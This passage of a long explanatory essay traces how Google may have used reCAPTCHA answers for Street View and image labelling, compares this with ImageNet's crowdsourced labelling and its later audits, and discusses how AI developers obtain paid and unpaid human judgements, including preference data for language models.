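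The value of the answers is harder to estimate because it depends on what Google did with them. Google would have to disclose how many answers it combined into each label, how many of those labels it used in a product or training set, and what it paid contractors for similar labels at the time. If it stored most of the image answers without ever using them, those answers were worth nothing, even though users spent time giving them.

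## What Google's systems learned from street numbers and image grids

Von Ahn's group published every step between a visitor's answer and the finished transcript for scanned books, but Google has not done the same for house numbers or image grids. Google has said in general terms that the answers improved its maps and went into machine-learning datasets, and its engineers have described a program that learned to read house numbers. But claims that the answers trained any particular program are mostly inference, including the popular claim that reCAPTCHA's puzzles trained the vision systems in Waymo's driverless cars.

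### House numbers in the test

When Google began showing house numbers in March 2012, each test paired one photograph with distorted text. A spokesperson told InfoWorld that the experiment used only street addresses, not street names or traffic signs. Software has to find a number to cut it out of a photograph, but it doesn't have to read it. Stevens's conclusion that Google's software could already read the numbers therefore doesn't quite follow from Google's statement that it was using them to improve Street View.

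The test would have worked whether Google knew the house number or the text. It could grade visitors on the one it knew and collect their readings of the other. Some later tests, such as the one Eric Goldman captured on Gmail's sign-up page in 2015, asked only for a number, so Google had to know the number to grade visitors. Those tests could at most have confirmed a reading Google already had.

In 2012 Google denied that it wanted visitors to fill gaps in its map data or check it. But by 2016 Google was saying on its product page, under the heading "Stop a bot. Improve a map", that people were verifying text from Street View and that it used their answers to make Google Maps "more precise and complete". Both statements could have been true when Google made them, if a security experiment turned out to produce useful answers. The 2016 statement is good evidence that house-number answers reached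 Google Maps, but Google could have used them only to correct individual addresses, without training software to read other house numbers.

### A network that reads the whole number

In *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery* (2013), Ian Goodfellow and four colleagues at Google described software that could read the remaining street numbers. Earlier programs usually located a number, cut it into digits and then identified each digit. A bad cut ruined everything after it, as it did in reCAPTCHA's book transcripts. Goodfellow's team trained a single neural network to read the complete number directly from the pixels. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple calculations. The version that performed best on a public set of photographs had eleven layers between the picture and the answer.

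The network makes several predictions from the same picture at once. One is the number of digits, L. The others are the first digit, S₁, the second digit, S₂, and so on, up to five. For a photograph X, the probability that it shows a particular number with n digits, s₁ to sₙ, is

P(s₁…sₙ | X) = P(L = n | X) × P(S₁ = s₁ | X) × … × P(Sₙ = sₙ | X)

Suppose the photograph shows "175" and the 7 is a little worn. The network might give a probability of 0.99 to a length of three, 0.98 to a first digit of 1, 0.95 to a second digit of 7 and 0.99 to a third digit of 5. Multiplying these gives "175" a probability of about 0.91. If the network gives a probability of 0.04 to a second digit of 1, "115" has a probability of about 0.04, so the program chooses "175".

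Engineers can train the network with only a picture and the correct number, without marking where each digit is. Visitors supply that number when they type a house number into reCAPTCHA. This makes it plausible that Google trained the network on reCAPTCHA answers, though it isn't evidence that it did.

On the public photographs, the network read more than 96% of whole numbers and 97.84% of individual digits correctly. On Google's harder collection, which had tens of millions of transcribed numbers, it read over 90% of whole numbers correctly. That error rate would be a problem for a map, but the network also assigns a probability to the number it chooses, which shows how far to trust it. When the researchers left the least certain 11% of the harder photographs unread, accuracy on the rest rose to 98%, about as good as human operators.

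By then, the system had helped Google extract close to 100 million street numbers worldwide. Google matched the numbers with addresses it already had, so it could place each address at the right building instead of estimating its position along the street.

### Where the training labels came from

The public photographs came from Street View House Numbers, a dataset that Yuval Netzer and colleagues at Stanford University and Google released in 2011. They labelled it using software and paid Mechanical Turk workers, and finished before house numbers appeared in reCAPTCHA.

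The source of Google's much larger collection is less clear. Goodfellow and colleagues described it as an internal dataset and did not say who transcribed it. reCAPTCHA could easily have supplied the transcriptions. If one in a hundred of the 100 million daily tests had shown an unknown house number, and each number needed about 2.6 answers, visitors would have transcribed about 385,000 numbers a day, or 30 million in eleven weeks. The researchers published 21 months after the experiment began.

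One of Goodfellow's co-authors, Vinay Shet, was reCAPTCHA's product manager when he announced the checkbox a year later. Google also wrote that the system used "some of the technology from the Street View and reCAPTCHA teams". But the reCAPTCHA team might have contributed only the distorted text on which the researchers tested their network, and not users' answers. Google was also extracting information from Street View before the experiment, and the comparison with "human operators" suggests that it had staff or contractors reading numbers. Some reCAPTCHA answers probably ended up in the collection, given how well they suited the job, but no published evidence shows that they did or how many there were.

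Reaching 99.8% accuracy on reCAPTCHA's hardest text did not require human labels. Goodfellow and colleagues called that text synthetic, meaning that software had produced it by distorting known letters. Each picture came with its answer, so the researchers could train a network on as many examples as they liked.

This weakens a common account of how reCAPTCHA v1 failed. The narrator of a video explainer transcribed by VoiceTube says that people taught machines to read by solving the tests, and that every solved test made the bots smarter. But Google kept the answers and did not share them with bot writers. Attackers who wanted labelled examples could generate distorted words or pay people to type them. Visitors may have helped Google's own software read house numbers and old print, but programs would have learned to read distorted text without them.

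### How an image grid could produce labels

The image grids that Google introduced with v2 could collect new labels in the same way as the two-word test, by mixing pictures with known and unknown answers. For example, a visitor might see nine photographs and have to tap every bus. The number is invented because Google has not published its own figures.

| Photographs | What Google knows | What the visitor does | Result |
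|---|---|---|---|
| Three | They contain a bus | Taps all three | Counts towards passing |
| Three | They contain no bus | Leaves all three | Counts towards passing |
| Three | Nothing certain | Taps one | One vote for "bus" and two for "no bus" |

The visitor's answers on the six known photographs determine whether they pass, and their answers on the other three count as votes. A visitor who can't tell which photographs are known has to examine all nine. Once enough people have agreed about an unknown photograph, Google can use it to check later visitors, just as v1 turned unknown words into control words.

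But unknown photographs make the test less secure. A program guessing at random has a 1 in 512 chance of getting nine known photographs right, but a 1 in 64 chance if only six are known. Google could accept this because it did not judge visitors on their answers alone. Shet wrote that the puzzle was there "to elicit more cues" about a visitor the software was unsure of, and those cues could include how the person moved and clicked.

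Yes-or-no answers also need more votes than typed words, because two people who are both wrong about a photograph always give the same answer. Two people who misread a word usually type different mistakes, so the system can detect the disagreement. Google could ask more people or count its own software's guess as a vote, as reCAPTCHA v1 did with OCR.

Another kind of grid divides a single photograph into squares, and visitors select every square that contains, say, a traffic light. Their answers give a rough outline of the object instead of a label for the whole picture. They are also harder to grade, because a sliver of the traffic light often extends into the next square. According to the explainer transcribed by VoiceTube, the right answer for such a square is whatever most people choose. If so, visitors are in much the same position as players of the ESP Game, who had to guess what a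 stranger would type.

Google has confirmed much less than this. It acknowledges on its bug-report page that visitors can pass after choosing a wrong picture, which would happen if the answer for that picture was unknown. But Google might also allow a mistake, or pass someone whose behaviour looks human. Shet described the grid as image labelling but did not say that Google would keep the labels.

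On the reCAPTCHA product page, under "Stop a bot. Build a bot", Google told website owners that it compiled "high quality human labelled images" into datasets that "can be used" to train machine-learning systems, and that research communities benefited. So Google collected image labels and at least intended them for training. The page doesn't name any dataset, any program trained on the labels, or any research group that received them.

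### The claim about Waymo's cars

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's driverless-car project and became a separate company under Google's parent, Alphabet, in December 2016. Around that time, many people noticed that reCAPTCHA kept asking them about traffic lights, crosswalks and buses. The YouTube channel CGP Grey drew the connection in *How Machines Learn*, a 2017 video whose narrator wonders why there are so many questions about driving. By March 2018, TechRadar's *Captcha if you can* was telling readers that solving the puzzles gave them "a very small role in piloting a driverless car".

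When the journalist Mark Healy tried to check the claim, Waymo would not confirm it. Its spokesman said only that the company used many different labelling methods, without naming them. The refusal is weak evidence either way, since companies often keep their training methods secret.

Healy also asked engineers, who disagreed:

- A senior engineer at a luxury car maker thought the claim made sense, because Google had already used reCAPTCHA to improve its text recognition and image labelling was the next step.
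- Michael Cutter, who ran computer vision at the farming start-up Tortuga, was confident that Google used the answers somehow, because training data was too valuable to waste. He suspected that it used them to double-check its software's decisions.
- An unnamed vision engineer thought Waymo had little need for them. He pointed to DNNresearch, a company Google bought in 2013, whose methods he said could generate their own training data.

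None of them claimed to know what Waymo did. The third argument is also weaker than it sounds, because DNNresearch's founders had become known for a program trained on more than a million photographs that people had labelled. Cutter's suggestion is the most plausible, since a grid is an easy way to check software that is already fairly good. But that software could just as easily be for Google Maps as for a car.

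In May 2021 a Google spokesperson denied the claim to Vox and said that Google used the answers only to improve Google Maps. This is the most direct statement on the subject, though Google had a reason to deny the claim. It is also hard to reconcile with the older product page, which listed machine-learning datasets as well as maps. Perhaps Google had stopped the wider use by 2021, or perhaps the spokesperson was counting machine learning as part of improving maps, because a program that finds crosswalks in Street View pictures has to learn from labelled ones. The denial described current practice, so it does not rule out that the car project used the answers in 2015 or 2016, when it was still part of Google.

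A simpler explanation for the driving theme is that Google takes most Street View pictures from cars, so they show what a driver would see. Street furniture is also useful for Google Maps, and according to the statement Gizmodo printed, Google was already extracting traffic signs for Maps in 2012. Users in 2016 reported clues about storefronts and rivers, which belong on a map but are of little use for steering, and Shet's first examples in 2014 were cats and turkeys.

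The answers would also have been a poor fit for much of the work of training a driverless car, which has to detect where an object is, how far away it is and how it is moving. The recorded drives that Waymo released to researchers in 2019 had boxes around vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists in laser scans and camera images, and the labels tracked each object over time. A grid answer shows only that some part of a still picture contains a traffic light. It could help to train or check a program that recognises traffic lights, but it could not replace the boxes.

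So the claim is possible but unproven, and the evidence leans against the strong version, in which reCAPTCHA was a main source of Waymo's labels. Waymo could settle the question by publishing where its training labels came from, including any it inherited from Google before 2017. The photographs offer a partial check. Matching a large sample of grid pictures to Street View would support Google's account, while finding pictures from Waymo's own cameras would be strong evidence against it. But even if every picture matched, Waymo could have used labelled Street View pictures too.

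### What Google says in 2026

Google's legal role in reCAPTCHA changed from data controller to data processor on 2 April 2026. Google Cloud told customers in an email, *Google transitions to data processor for reCAPTCHA starting Apr 2, 2026* (2026), that Google would from then on process their data only for their use of the service. The change applied worldwide, according to heise online's *No more data collection frenzy*.

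Sheik (2026), a Google employee, wrote in *Switching Google’s role with reCAPTCHA from Data Controller to Data Processor* that Google would use customers' data "only as necessary to provide and maintain reCAPTCHA" and to keep its defences effective against new threats. If "data" includes answers to image puzzles, Google can still use them to grade later visitors or improve its bot detection, but it can no longer use them for Google Maps, nor can it use them for cars.

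It may not include the image labels. The controller and processor roles concern personal data, and a tally showing that eight people out of ten saw a bus is not information about any of the ten. Google could argue that such a tally falls outside the rules, although it would have to process each person's answer to produce the tally. The announcement mentions neither image labels nor the answers Google collected before April 2026.

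Several customers who replied to Sheik worried instead about how a website could instruct Google when Google wrote the contract and the website could only accept it. A European data protection officer welcomed the change because regulators had been unsure whether Google used reCAPTCHA data for its other products. But he pointed out that Google could not run one standard service on different instructions from every customer, so in practice Google would use the contract to tell websites what it does.

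Visitors now get even less information from the test itself. Google said it would remove the links to its privacy policy and terms from the reCAPTCHA badge because those documents no longer apply. It left websites to explain what happens to visitors' data.

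## Whether ImageNet was labelled on the same model

Google has said little about what it did with reCAPTCHA's image answers, but Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues published how they labelled ImageNet, another large collection of photographs. Li, a computer scientist then at Princeton University, started ImageNet in 2007, and the team released it in 2009. From 2010 to 2017 it supplied the pictures for a yearly contest in which programs had to name the objects in photographs. Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students won by a wide margin in 2012 with a neural network trained on ImageNet, and within two years all the leading entries were neural networks. If AI data labelling grew out of reCAPTCHA, ImageNet's method should show its influence.

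ImageNet's labels came from paid workers on Mechanical Turk, not from CAPTCHAs. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) describe the method in *ImageNet*, the paper that introduced the collection. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) confirm in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that the contest's pictures were labelled the same way.

### Nineteen years of clicking

Li first tried to do the work with students, and thought of paying undergraduates $10 an hour. In slides for a talk, *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, Li (2010) showed why this would not work. She wanted 40,000 categories, with 10,000 candidate pictures for each and about three people to check every picture. At two pictures a second, that takes

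40,000 × 10,000 × 3 ÷ 2 = 600 million seconds ≈ 19 years.

The estimate is for one student working around the clock. At 2,000 working hours a year it comes to 83 years, close to the 90 years Li has mentioned elsewhere. A hundred students could have finished in ten months, but at $10 an hour they would have cost about $1.7 million. According to Princeton University's *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind*, Li was an assistant professor with limited resources. Two pictures a second is also very fast, because it leaves time for only a glance at each picture and hardly any time to click.

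Li's team then tried having software choose the pictures, with people helping, but gave this up too. Li and her student Jia Deng explained in the slides for *Where have we been?* (2017) that a dataset built by software could only be as good as the best software of the time, and the team wanted a dataset that would make software better.

A graduate student told Li about Mechanical Turk in a corridor. According to Li's 2010 slides, the team discovered crowdsourcing in the summer of 2008. ImageNet had no pictures that July, 3 million by December and 11 million by April 2010. Li counted more than 25,000 workers hired in 2008 and 2009, and the 2017 slides give a total of 49,000 from 167 countries.

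Labelling ImageNet took little time compared with the time people spent on CAPTCHAs, which von Ahn estimated in 2011 at about 500,000 hours a day worldwide. reCAPTCHA's users could therefore have labelled ImageNet many times over, but Li's team did not run a CAPTCHA and had to hire people.

### From a dictionary to a labelled picture

The categories came from WordNet, a database of English that psychologists and linguists at Princeton had been building since the 1980s. WordNet groups words by meaning and arranges the meanings in a tree, so a husky is a kind of working dog, which is a kind of dog, and so on up to mammal. Li's team hoped to find 500 to 1,000 good pictures for most of its roughly 80,000 noun entries.

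Software collected candidate images by sending each category's name and synonyms to several image search engines. To get more pictures, it added words from the broader category above it, as in "whippet dog", and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced more than 10,000 candidates per category on average, most of them wrong. Li reported that 26% of candidates in an average mammal category showed the right animal. The figure was 80% for bottlenose dolphins and 4% for walruses.

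Workers then removed the wrong images. Each worker saw a grid of candidates with the category's definition and a link to Wikipedia, and clicked on every picture that contained the object, even if something partly hid it. Some workers didn't read the definition, which mattered for unusual meanings, such as WordNet's entry for "keyboard" as a holder with hooks for keys. Li's team added a short quiz to make sure workers had read the definition.

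Several people judged each picture, and the number depended on the category. For each one, the team first had at least ten workers vote on a sample of pictures. It used those votes to calculate how likely a picture was to be correct after any combination of answers. The remaining pictures went to one worker after another until this likelihood reached a set threshold. Deng and colleagues printed some of the figures for two categories:

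| Votes so far | Chance that it is a cat | Chance that it is a Burmese cat |
|---|---|---|
| One no | 7% | 23% |
| One yes, one no | 46% | 49% |
| One yes | 85% | 69% |
| Two yes, one no | 85% | 68% |
| Two yes | 97% | 83% |
| Three yes | 99% | 90% |

They also printed six workers' votes on three possible Burmese cats. For one picture the votes were, in order, yes, yes, yes, no, yes and no. The paper doesn't give the confidence needed to accept a picture, but if it was 90%, the first three votes would have been enough. Confidence that the picture showed a Burmese cat would be 69% after the first yes, 83% after the second and 90% after the third, so it would go into ImageNet under that label. The fourth and sixth workers, who disagreed, would never have seen it. If the question had been whether the picture showed any kind of cat, two yes votes would have been enough.

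The workers split evenly on another of the three pictures. Its first three votes were yes, no and no, so the system would have had to collect more votes.

By 2009 ImageNet had 3.2 million pictures in 5,247 categories, and by August 2014 it had 14.2 million in 21,841. The contest used 1,000 of the categories, with about 1.2 million pictures for training and 150,000 for checking the results. To measure accuracy, Deng and colleagues had a separate group of people check 80 categories of mammals and vehicles, and 99.7% of the pictures were correctly labelled. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the contest's test pictures and found five errors, which is also 99.7% accuracy.

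### How the two systems compare

| | ImageNet | reCAPTCHA |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Click on the pictures that show a named thing | Type two words (v1) or, sometimes, click on pictures (v2) |
| Why people did it | To earn money | To get into a website |
| Pay | A small sum per task | None |
| Ways to refuse | Choose another task | Ask for a different test or leave the website |
| Checks on quality | Votes, with more for difficult categories, and a quiz on the definition | A control word and votes (v1); not published for v2 |
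| Who received the result | Researchers, free of charge | The Internet Archive, The New York Times and later Google |

ImageNet and reCAPTCHA both split a huge job into tasks that took seconds, gave them to strangers and relied on several answers to each task. Both also saved effort by stopping once enough people agreed.

The differences in pay and choice matter more for the ethical dispute. Mechanical Turk workers knew they were working, and could decline to label ImageNet's pictures without losing access to anything else. The critics' complaints about disclosure and refusal therefore mostly don't apply to ImageNet, though whether it paid workers enough is a separate question. Li evidently expected that question, since one of her 2010 slides reads "So are we exploiting chained prisoners?" and the next few give figures on who the workers were.

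ImageNet did use photographs without asking or paying the people who took them. The photographs came from other people's websites and were found through search engines.

Paying for each answer also changed how the team checked the work. For part of the contest, workers had to draw a tight box around each object. This takes much longer than clicking on a picture, so paying several people to draw the same box and comparing the results would have been expensive. Instead, one worker drew a box, another checked it, and a third checked whether every object had one. The two checking tasks included some pictures whose answers the team already knew. These were the closest ImageNet came to reCAPTCHA's control word, though they did not decide whether anybody got into a website. In a test on 2,000 pictures, 97.9% had a box around every object, and 99.2% of the boxes were accurate.

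### Did ImageNet get the idea from reCAPTCHA?

Mechanical Turk predates reCAPTCHA's launch by eighteen months. Amazon announced it on 2 November 2005, according to KubeDojo's *Data Becomes Infrastructure*, a chapter of an online history of AI. The underlying patent was filed in 2001, and KubeDojo's *The Human API* lists its inventors as Venky Harinarayan, Anand Rajaraman and Anand Ranganathan. Amazon used the system to find duplicate pages in its own catalogue before opening it to outside customers. The name comes from an eighteenth-century chess-playing "machine" with a human player hidden inside.

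So Mechanical Turk did not come from reCAPTCHA. Li's team could still have got the idea of using a crowd from reCAPTCHA, because it had been running for more than a year when they started labelling and they had probably solved reCAPTCHAs themselves.

The available evidence suggests that ImageNet's labelling was not modelled on reCAPTCHA. Li credits the student who showed her Mechanical Turk. The *Science* paper on reCAPTCHA, which suggested that a similar method might tag images, came out in August 2008, after ImageNet's labelling had begun. Deng and colleagues list 28 references, and none is about reCAPTCHA. They cite a 2008 paper by Alexander Sorokin and David Forsyth for the use of Mechanical Turk on pictures.

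They do cite von Ahn and Dabbish's paper on the ESP Game, as does the team's poster from the same year, ImageNet (2009). But they cite it mainly to explain why they needed something better, and they had three criticisms:

- Players in a hurry type the obvious word. They put "bird" where a researcher might want "sparrow", so most of the game's labels for animals sat at the same middling level of detail.
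- A typed word can be ambiguous. If two players agree on "bank", nobody knows whether they mean a river bank or a financial one.
- Most of the results were not public. Researchers could get only about 60,000 of the labelled pictures.

WordNet solved the problems of detail and ambiguity. ImageNet's workers did not have to think of the word "sparrow"; they were given it and only had to say whether the picture showed one. Russakovsky and colleagues later described labelling games as "a related line of work", which seems about right.

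The lack of a citation doesn't prove that reCAPTCHA had no influence, and a recollection or an early email from someone on the team could still show that it did. But the features the two systems share are poor evidence that one came from the other, because those features are older than both, and people who need reliable answers from unreliable sources tend to think of asking more than once. Archives were already using key and verify, in which two typists enter the same text. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way of combining several doctors' judgements of the same patient while estimating how often each doctor was wrong.

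Parallel invention is therefore the better explanation. The closest resemblance between the two projects is the task of clicking on matching pictures in a grid, and ImageNet used it first. Li's workers were doing this in 2008, six years before Google put a similar task into reCAPTCHA v2. There is no evidence that Google copied ImageNet either.

### What later audits found

Starting from a ready-made label had a drawback that took about ten years to measure. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) pointed out that "does this picture show X?" is a leading question. Workers saw one label at a time and did not know what the other categories were. Someone shown a small terrier and the name of a terrier breed will probably say yes, without knowing that the contest has 24 kinds of terrier.

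To measure the effect, the researchers took 10,000 of the contest's pictures and asked new workers the original question about several plausible labels for each. For nearly 40% of the pictures, workers accepted another label at least as often as ImageNet's. When the researchers showed the labels together and asked for the best one, workers chose far fewer labels. So for many pictures, the search engine had effectively determined the label, and the workers' approval was weak evidence that it was right.

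More than a fifth of the pictures in the sample also had more than one correct label, because they contained objects from several of the contest's categories. In nearly a third of those, most workers thought that ImageNet had labelled something other than the main object.

*Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) asked a better question by having people judge several possible labels for a picture. Programs first suggested labels for all 50,000 pictures in the contest's validation set, which researchers use to compare programs. Where the programs all agreed with ImageNet, the researchers kept its label, which left about 25,000 pictures for people to examine. Five people saw each of these with up to eight labels and judged whether each label applied. A picture labelled "quill" showed a feather boa, and one labelled "passenger car" showed a school bus. Some categories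 were impossible to tell apart, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". The researchers combined the answers using Dawid and Skene's method from 1979, which did better than a simple majority vote.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a program to pick out 5,440 suspicious labels in the same 50,000 pictures, then showed each to five Mechanical Turk workers. The researchers counted a label as wrong unless at least three workers supported it. By that rule, 2,916 labels were wrong, or 5.8% of the whole set. The true number must be higher, since nobody checked the other 44,560 pictures.

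In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, the most thorough audit and one of the newest, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) trained seven people to relabel the validation set from scratch. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that a third of the pictures needed more than one label. The 12% includes the 3.8% of pictures that showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compares this relabelling with the one by Beyer and colleagues. By Guo's counting rules, 11.1% of ImageNet's labels are wrong according to the newer set and 15.7% according to the older one. The two sets agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of pictures. These figures imply that both sets reject the label for about 6.4% of pictures, since (11.1 + 15.7 − 14) ÷ 2 = 6.4. This is a cautious estimate of the clear mistakes, and is close to the figure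 from Northcutt and colleagues.

In their original checks, Russakovsky and colleagues found only five errors in 1,500 pictures, a rate of 0.3%. If the true rate had been 6%, they should have found about 90, and chance cannot explain a gap that large. The checkers probably missed errors because they looked at each picture with its proposed label, as the workers had, and judged whether the label was acceptable. "Passenger car" seems a reasonable label for a school bus if the checker doesn't know that "school bus" is also on the list.

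ImageNet remained useful despite these errors. Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels did not change the ranking of the programs they tested. In the 2026 audit, the new labels raised the scores of programs trained on ImageNet by at most 1.2 percentage points. But programs also learned some of the collection's quirks. Pictures labelled "desktop computer" usually show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk as well. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a program choosing at random among the correct answers would match ImageNet's label 30% of the time. Two of the best programs matched it 71% of the time, so they had learned which correct answer ImageNet's makers happened to use.

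### Why agreement proves less about a category than about a word

A printed word has one right answer, because a printer set particular letters. Readers can all misread it, as they might with an old "long s", but the rest of the sentence or another copy of the book can settle the matter. A photograph may have several right answers or none, and sometimes the only way to settle a dispute is to change the definition of the category. The 2026 audit team had expected to write its instructions in advance, but revised them repeatedly as the annotators found new cases, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun.

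People are also more likely to make the same mistake about a category, and the Burmese cat figures show how much this matters. If workers made their mistakes independently, each yes vote would multiply the odds that the picture was correct by the same amount. The odds were 2.23 to 1 after one yes (69% against 31%), 0.30 to 1 after one no, and 0.96 to 1 after one of each. The odds before any vote must then be

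2.23 × 0.30 ÷ 0.96 ≈ 0.69,

and each yes multiplies them by 2.23 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 3.2. After three yes votes they should be 0.69 × 3.2³, or about 23 to 1, which is a 96% chance of a Burmese cat. The figure in the table is 90%. A picture with three yes votes was therefore wrong about one time in ten, when independent mistakes would have made it wrong one time in 24.

Even 90% may be too high, because the team seems to have estimated these percentages from the workers' own votes, without having an expert on cat breeds check them. If all ten workers in the sample mistook another brown cat for a Burmese, their answer would have counted as correct.

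Volkov and colleagues found a case like this in a photograph of a snake that ImageNet labelled "Saharan horned viper", a species that looks almost identical to the American sidewinder. They traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah, and the snake was a sidewinder. Asking more strangers would hardly have helped, because they would have been just as untrained. The researchers cite earlier work in which one expert's label was better than the average of ten from a crowd when the categories were very similar.

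Some pictures are easier to label. Northcutt and colleagues checked nine other datasets in the same way, including MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits and the one most like reCAPTCHA's words. They found errors in 0.15% of MNIST's labels and 0.54% of those in CIFAR-10, which has ten broad categories such as cats and ships. In CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the figure was 5.85%, almost the same as in ImageNet. Votes on photographs seem to work well when the categories are few and easy to tell apart.

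For some categories, no number of votes could have produced a good label. The full ImageNet took 2,832 categories of people from WordNet, including slurs and judgements of character such as "kleptomaniac". Workers voted on these pictures in the same way as on pictures of cats, but they could only judge whether a stranger looked like a kleptomaniac to them. In September 2019, amid public criticism, the ImageNet team marked 1,593 of the people categories as offensive or sensitive and announced it would remove them, along with about 600,000 pictures. The removal barely affected the ImageNet contest, because only three of its 1,000 categories were kinds of people, such as scuba divers.

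## How later AI systems obtain human judgements, paid and unpaid

ImageNet's workers earned a small sum for each task on Mechanical Turk, and AI companies still pay for many human judgements. The companies also get judgements free from people who are using chatbots or trying to get into a website.

### Pay on Mechanical Turk

Amazon Mechanical Turk listed prices by the task, so hourly earnings were hard to determine. Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, calculated them using a browser plug-in that recorded when workers accepted and submitted each task and what it paid. Between September 2014 and January 2017, it logged 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% earned more than the federal minimum wage of $7.25.

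Yet the average customer on the site paid $11.58 an hour. Both figures can be right because the customers who paid least posted much more of the work. Suppose nine customers each post ten tasks that pay $12 an hour, and one other customer posts 1,000 tasks that pay $2 an hour. The average customer pays $11 an hour, but the average task pays about $2.83 an hour.

Workers also did unpaid work, such as searching for tasks, starting tasks they didn't finish and doing work that the customer then rejected. When the researchers counted gaps of up to a minute between tasks as working time, median pay for a stretch of work fell from $3.18 an hour to $1.77.

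The workers had all chosen to install a tool that showed them their hourly pay, and half of them logged about six hours of work or less, so the results may not describe people who did this for a living. They also date from several years after ImageNet's labelling. Still, at $2 an hour, which is closer to what people were getting for small online tasks, the reCAPTCHA hours that Searles and colleagues valued at $6.1 billion would be worth about $1.6 billion.

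### How preference data trains a language model

ImageNet's workers could say whether a photograph showed a cat. A chatbot's reply is harder to label, because most questions have many acceptable answers. People can more easily judge which of two replies is better. Researchers call these judgements preference data.

Human judgements come in late in training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company starts with a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on examples of ideal responses. The model then responds to new prompts, and the company rates the responses using one or more "reward signals" and trains the model to make highly rated responses more likely.

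One common reward signal is a second program, called a reward model, that has learned from people's comparisons to give any response a score. It usually relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If responses A and B have scores a and b, the predicted chance that a person will prefer A is

P(A preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − a))

Suppose somebody asks how to get red wine out of a wool carpet. Response A suggests blotting the stain and using cold water. Response B is longer and more confident, but recommends bleach, which damages wool. The reward model was trained on many comparisons in which people chose long, confident answers, so it gives A a score of 1.0 and B a score of 1.5. The formula then predicts a 38% chance that a person will prefer A.

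The annotator prefers A, so training adjusts the scores in proportion to the prediction's error, which is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. If each score moves by half the error, A rises to 1.31, B falls to 1.19, and the predicted chance of choosing A goes up to 53%. If the reward model had already given A a 95% chance, the same judgement would have moved each score by only 0.025.

Training changes the two scores by adjusting the reward model's internal numbers, which also changes the scores of similar responses. After enough comparisons, the reward model can score millions of responses that no person has read. A single preference can slightly affect how a chatbot answers everyone, whereas a word typed into reCAPTCHA v1 filled one gap in one transcript.

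Preferences are also harder to check than typed words. A worker who prefers the bleach answer is wrong, but two careful people can disagree about whether a short answer is better than a thorough one. A company that discards the minority view in such cases is choosing to train the model on the majority's taste.

### From annotators to paid experts

Large AI developers buy much of this work from labelling companies, including the well-known Scale AI and Surge AI. *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), a report by the news agency AFP published in Dawn, gives the example of a model that learns to write autopsy reports only after people have sorted and annotated thousands of items.

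*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America and the group TechEquity, describes complaints from data workers in the United States, including low wages, unpaid training, time spent waiting for tasks and sudden loss of access to work. The workers did value the flexibility. Many of their complaints resemble what Hara and colleagues measured on Mechanical Turk, where unpaid time greatly lowered hourly earnings.

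Labelling companies have since started hiring more professionals. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) explains why in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"). Chatbots trained on people's ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still unreliable. Programming was an exception, because a computer can run code and check whether it works. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies began paying professionals to write detailed criteria for good work.

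Three 19-year-olds founded Mercor in 2023 to recruit engineers, and it now supplies many of these professionals. The company says about 30,000 people work through its platform each week, and investors valued it at $10 billion in 2025. The article follows a writer, given the pseudonym Katya, who had lost her content marketing work to AI. An AI interviewed her, and she agreed to a background check and to monitoring software on her computer. She then joined several hundred people on a project where each task took hours. They invented questions for a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed everything that made the answer ideal.

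Katya enjoyed the work and thought it paid well. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. Managers spoke only of "the client", and nobody told her whose model she was training. The main complaints about reCAPTCHA, that people were unpaid and didn't know they were working, do not apply to her. But someone who clicked the information button on a reCAPTCHA in 2008 could find out more about what the work was for than she was told.

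Advertised pay for experts can be very high, but an hourly rate is a poor guide to what people earn unless it comes with some promise of hours. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney. Katya, who had no promise of hours, had first come across Mercor through an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour and up. At $45 an hour, two eight-hour days come to $720. If a writer has no other work for the rest of a fortnight, that averages $9 an hour over two full-time weeks.

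Some people do this work because they have few alternatives. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees and people with full-time jobs who want extra income. Those with full-time jobs can easily turn down a bad contract, but one worker, Katya, needed money for rent and accepted a second project on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes before the induction began.

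### Workers who ask a language model

Companies pay for human judgements partly because they want something a model could not have produced. But workers paid by the task earn more if they finish quickly, which gives them a reason to use a language model. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West hired people on Mechanical Turk to summarise the abstracts of research papers. They recorded keystrokes, which can reveal pasted text, and trained a program to recognise machine-written summaries. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

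Summarising is one of the easiest tasks to hand to a chatbot, so the share of workers using one was probably lower for tasks such as drawing boxes on photographs. In a follow-up study, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), about 30% of workers on a summarising task used language models when nobody told them not to. Asking workers not to use them and making it harder to copy and paste cut this share by about half.

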